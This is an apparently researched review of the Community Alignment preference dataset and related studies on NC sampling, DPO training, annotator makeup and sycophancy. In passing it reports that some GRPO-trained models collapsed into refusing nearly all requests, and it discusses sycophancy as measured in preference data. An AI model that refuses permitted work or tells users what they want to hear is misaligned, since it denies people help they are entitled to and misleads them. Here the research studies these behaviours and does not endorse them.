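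With GRPO, some models trained on independently sampled answers collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything. The researchers therefore often used a stronger penalty for independent sampling than for NC sampling, which left the NC-trained models freer to change and made the comparison uneven. Where the penalties were equal, NC sampling still did better. For the 8B model and traditional values, its win rate was 82.7%, compared with 51.2% for independent draws from one model.

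One objection to the experiment is that the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge was 85.8% accurate on the traditional and secular-rational dimension and 78.3% on the other. Zhang and colleagues reply that the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, whatever they are, and that only the candidate answers differ between conditions. If training can't recover the preferences of the judge that supplied the labels, the candidate answers are probably the cause.

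This is a good defence of the negative result about independent sampling. It is a weaker defence of the positive one, because a model could win by picking up phrases that the judge associates with tradition, without becoming more appealing to people who hold traditional values. The authors also call the positive result "comparatively weaker", but for a different reason. They tested only the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and would ideally have shown that NC sampling helps with many other kinds of preference.

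The quality of sampled answers, as well as their range, affects what DPO can learn, according to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred answers matters most, and that greater contrast within pairs helps largely by improving those answers. If so, NC sampling may help someone with traditional values mainly because the best answer on offer suits that person better, and four varied but mediocre answers would help little.

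The order of training may matter as well. According to the second theorem of Chen and colleagues, answers that a model rarely gives by default should be the hardest to promote with DPO. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned on the chosen answers, which makes those answers more probable before DPO begins. For traditional values on the 8B model, fine-tuning alone brought the win rate to 69.6%, and DPO added 11.6 points. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for DPO without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much varied candidates would help a developer who skipped that step.

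## What does the Community Alignment dataset contain, and what has it been used to show?

Each conversation in Community Alignment starts with a prompt and four candidate answers. The annotator picks the answer they prefer and sometimes writes down why. One annotator, for example, preferred an answer for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. After choosing, the annotator sends a follow-up message, the model replies with four new answers, and the annotator chooses again. Each conversation lasts two to four turns.

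Annotators first worked through prepared prompts, then started their own conversations. The researchers prepared 1,146 prompts in English, on subjects such as travel, careers and personal writing, and professional translators translated them into the other languages. For the annotators' own conversations, the researchers asked them to raise something important to them, such as work, religion, family or politics. The researchers also told annotators to judge by their own opinion, not by what the company might want.

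Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to write every answer. In the first turn, three of the four answers came from NC sampling, and the fourth was a default response, which the model was instructed to keep short but complete. In later turns, all four came from NC sampling, so annotators could choose a default response only in the first turn. That could matter, given how popular the default was in the survey.

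### Size and structure

The February 2026 version of Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The first release, in July 2025, had almost 200,000 comparisons. The team then collected a second wave in September and October 2025, aimed at groups that had few participants in the first.

The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with Anthropic HH, a widely used collection of judgements about which answers are more helpful or less harmful.

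| | Anthropic HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | None | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

Prompts with many annotators let researchers test voting rules on real disagreements. For example, if four of ten people choose a religious reply to the grieving user, three choose one secular reply and three choose another, the religious reply gets the most votes even though six people chose a secular one. But each record gives only a first choice, so researchers would have to guess the rest of the order to test rules that need a full ranking.

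The same prompts could help train a model whose answers match the spread of opinion, though ten people give only a rough estimate of that spread. If 60% of a population prefers one of two answers, there is about a one in six chance that most of a sample of ten will prefer the other.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues built their own dataset of ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, with about three people rating each answer. Models trained on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on the majority's rating. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since keeping every rating gives about three times as many training labels.

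Having many conversations from each annotator helps with personalisation, because researchers can learn from some of a person's choices and test the result on the others. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM.

### Who the annotators were

A data-labelling company recruited the annotators and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Everyone began with ten training tasks. About 9% of these were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers fitted the prompt. For example, if the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other three answers might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. The team removed anyone who failed two tests. Auditors also read samples of the annotators' written reasons and looked for copied or AI-generated text. In total, the team removed more than 350 people.

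These checks limited who could take part, because the instructions were in English and annotators had to write their reasons in English so that the company's staff could audit them. The dataset therefore includes Hindi and Portuguese conversations but leaves out people in India and Brazil who don't know English, whose preferences may well differ.

The team wanted the annotators to resemble each country's users of generative AI, but the sample fell short in several ways.

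- People over 55 made up 12% of annotators in the United States and 4% in India. Many had trouble with the software and needed help by video call.
- The Indian sample was 69% male.
- In every country, between 74% and 82% of annotators had completed post-secondary education.

The researchers partly corrected for this by selecting balanced subsets totaling 2,215 people. The subsets match the targets for age, gender and ethnicity to within 5 percentage points, or 10 for the over-55s in France and Italy. They do not match on education, and the share with completed post-secondary education is still 71% to 79%. The age and gender targets describe AI users, so even a perfect match would not represent the whole population.

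The dataset is also limited in its topics. The researchers had Llama draft the prepared prompts and told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own conversations, but the prompts they have in common come from the prepared set. The dataset is therefore much less useful for studying how ten people disagree about abortion than how they disagree about a travel plan.

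### What the choices reflect

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven preference datasets, including Community Alignment, without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of answers, they converted both into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then used a small neural network to represent each difference with an average of four out of 32 features, and a language model to put the features into words. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

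Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a sensitive subject. Community Alignment's answers are fairly uniform in style and differ more in content and values, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Both projects gave annotators the same instruction for starting conversations about their values, so the researchers think the sampling method probably explains the contrast. This is evidence that NC sampling produced the intended kind of variety in the finished dataset as well as in the earlier tests.

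People's choices seem to depend heavily on usefulness and format. Win rates were 36 percentage points higher for direct, on-topic answers and 48 points lower for answers in paragraphs instead of bullet points. They were 17 points higher for answers that gave concrete steps rather than advice about mindset. They were 7 points lower for answers that recommended less-visited places, a feature that would probably have counted as self-expression in the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

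Answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, but this probably doesn't reflect opposition to sustainability itself. About three quarters of the annotators who gave a political position placed themselves in the centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. They warn that a reward model might learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

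This may be a side effect of NC sampling. A model told to represent diverse values will sometimes force a value into an answer that doesn't need one. When people reject that answer, the dataset records a preference against the value, even though they may have just wanted their question answered.

The written reasons provide a partial check on the analysis, because the method never used them. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, 60% of the reasons matched at least one feature active in that comparison, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

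Movva and colleagues also looked for features on which annotators differed. By far the largest differences were over formatting rather than values. Most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this preference from up to 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small but statistically significant, so annotators have some lasting individual preferences.

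### Do annotators reward agreement?

Critics often blame preference training for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference data encourage it. Three of the study's authors also worked on Community Alignment. The researchers used a language model to rate how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. They then calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable.

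The margin was 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, compared with 10.6 in Anthropic HH and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment still had the smallest margin when the researchers repeated the analysis with two other language models as graders.

One possible reason is that Community Alignment's candidate answers were too similar in agreeableness. The two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of its comparisons, compared with 52% in Chatbot Arena and 40% in Anthropic HH. NC sampling evidently varied the values in the answers more than how much they contradicted the user.

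But ties account for only a small part of the gap. When one answer was more agreeable, Community Alignment's annotators chose it about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in each of the other two datasets. If Community Alignment had as few ties as Anthropic HH and its annotators still chose the more agreeable answer 52% of the time, its margin would rise only to about 3 points. Its answers that weren't tied might also differ less in agreeableness than those in the other datasets, which counting ties doesn't measure.

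Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators and their instructions matter. Crowdworkers for Anthropic HH were asked to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request, and people on Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment's annotators came from a wider range of people and had their attention drawn to values. This explanation is plausible, but the study compares existing datasets that differ in all these ways at once, so it can't separate the effect of the people from the effect of the instructions.

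The results also depend on whether the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable in all three datasets, as one would hope. When they made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but -2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The Community Alignment margin may be indistinguishable from zero, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and chance could easily move the margin by 5 points in a category close to that size.

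### Training on the dataset

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) used the English part of the dataset to test a change to DPO. Ordinary DPO uses one value of the penalty strength *β* for every comparison, and this value also determines how decisive DPO assumes people's choices are. MixDPO instead learns a range of values from the data, so that some choices can count as stronger than others.

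They trained two small models and compared each with a version given only supervised fine-tuning on the same data. For Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary DPO won 70.7% of comparisons, and the two versions of MixDPO won 70.8% and 67.5%. For Pythia-2.8B, DPO won 35.9%, and the two versions of MixDPO won 41.2% and 47.6%. All three Pythia results are below 50%, so on this dataset MixDPO reduced the harm from preference training but did not make the training worthwhile.

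Of the three datasets Imai and colleagues tested, Community Alignment generally produced the widest range of preference strengths, and Anthropic HH tended to produce the narrowest. They interpret the wider range as a sign of more varied preferences. But because the method ignores who made each choice, it could also mean that some sets of answers were much easier to choose between than others. They also found that ordinary DPO tended to be worse at fitting the choices of less common education groups. Differences in answer length may contribute to this result, because the measure of fit compares the raw probabilities of answers.

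In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used Community Alignment as a baseline for a harder task, steering a model towards the typical values of a country. Their own dataset, also called PLURAL, is based on how 2,000 people in 20 countries answered a large international survey of values. Language models turned these answers into about 500,000 examples, each with a request for advice, a response that fits the person's values and a response that does not.

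To compare PLURAL with Community Alignment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on examples from each, separately for each country. They gave the models 900 dilemmas, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit. A language model scored the replies on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers measured how far these scores were from the country's own. PLURAL reduced this error by 27.7% for India. Community Alignment gave a moderate improvement for India and none for Brazil, even though it supplied about three times as many training examples as PLURAL for India and nearly twice as many for Brazil.

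The difference was smaller when people judged the replies. The researchers showed 72 evaluators in India and Brazil pairs of replies and asked which was more typical of their country's values. The estimated chance of choosing the PLURAL model's reply was 62% in India, 52% in Brazil and 57% overall, and only the Indian figure was clearly above 50%. The researchers used only the dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the difference would probably be harder to notice on a typical dilemma.

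Community Alignment was at a disadvantage in this test. The survey by Zhang and colleagues had found little difference between countries on everyday prompts, so training on Indian annotators' choices may mostly teach a model what annotators elsewhere also like. Language could also matter, because the Brazilian conversations are in Portuguese and PLURAL's training examples are all in English. DPO itself seems to be part of the problem, since even after training on PLURAL, the models for different countries differed only 18% as much as the countries themselves did.

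Agarwal and colleagues also criticize Community Alignment more generally for mainly recording preferences over generic assistant answers without isolating the values behind them. They cite Movva and colleagues, whose findings only partly support this. The candidate answers do differ in values, but format, relevance and practical usefulness seem to explain much of what people chose. The data may be enough for a developer who wants to know which answers people like, but learning what people value would require separating the effect of values from these other factors.

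PLURAL avoids the problem by starting from people's stated values, but nobody chose between its answers. Someone who said in a survey that children should be obedient might still not want a chatbot to say so when they ask it for help with a teenager.
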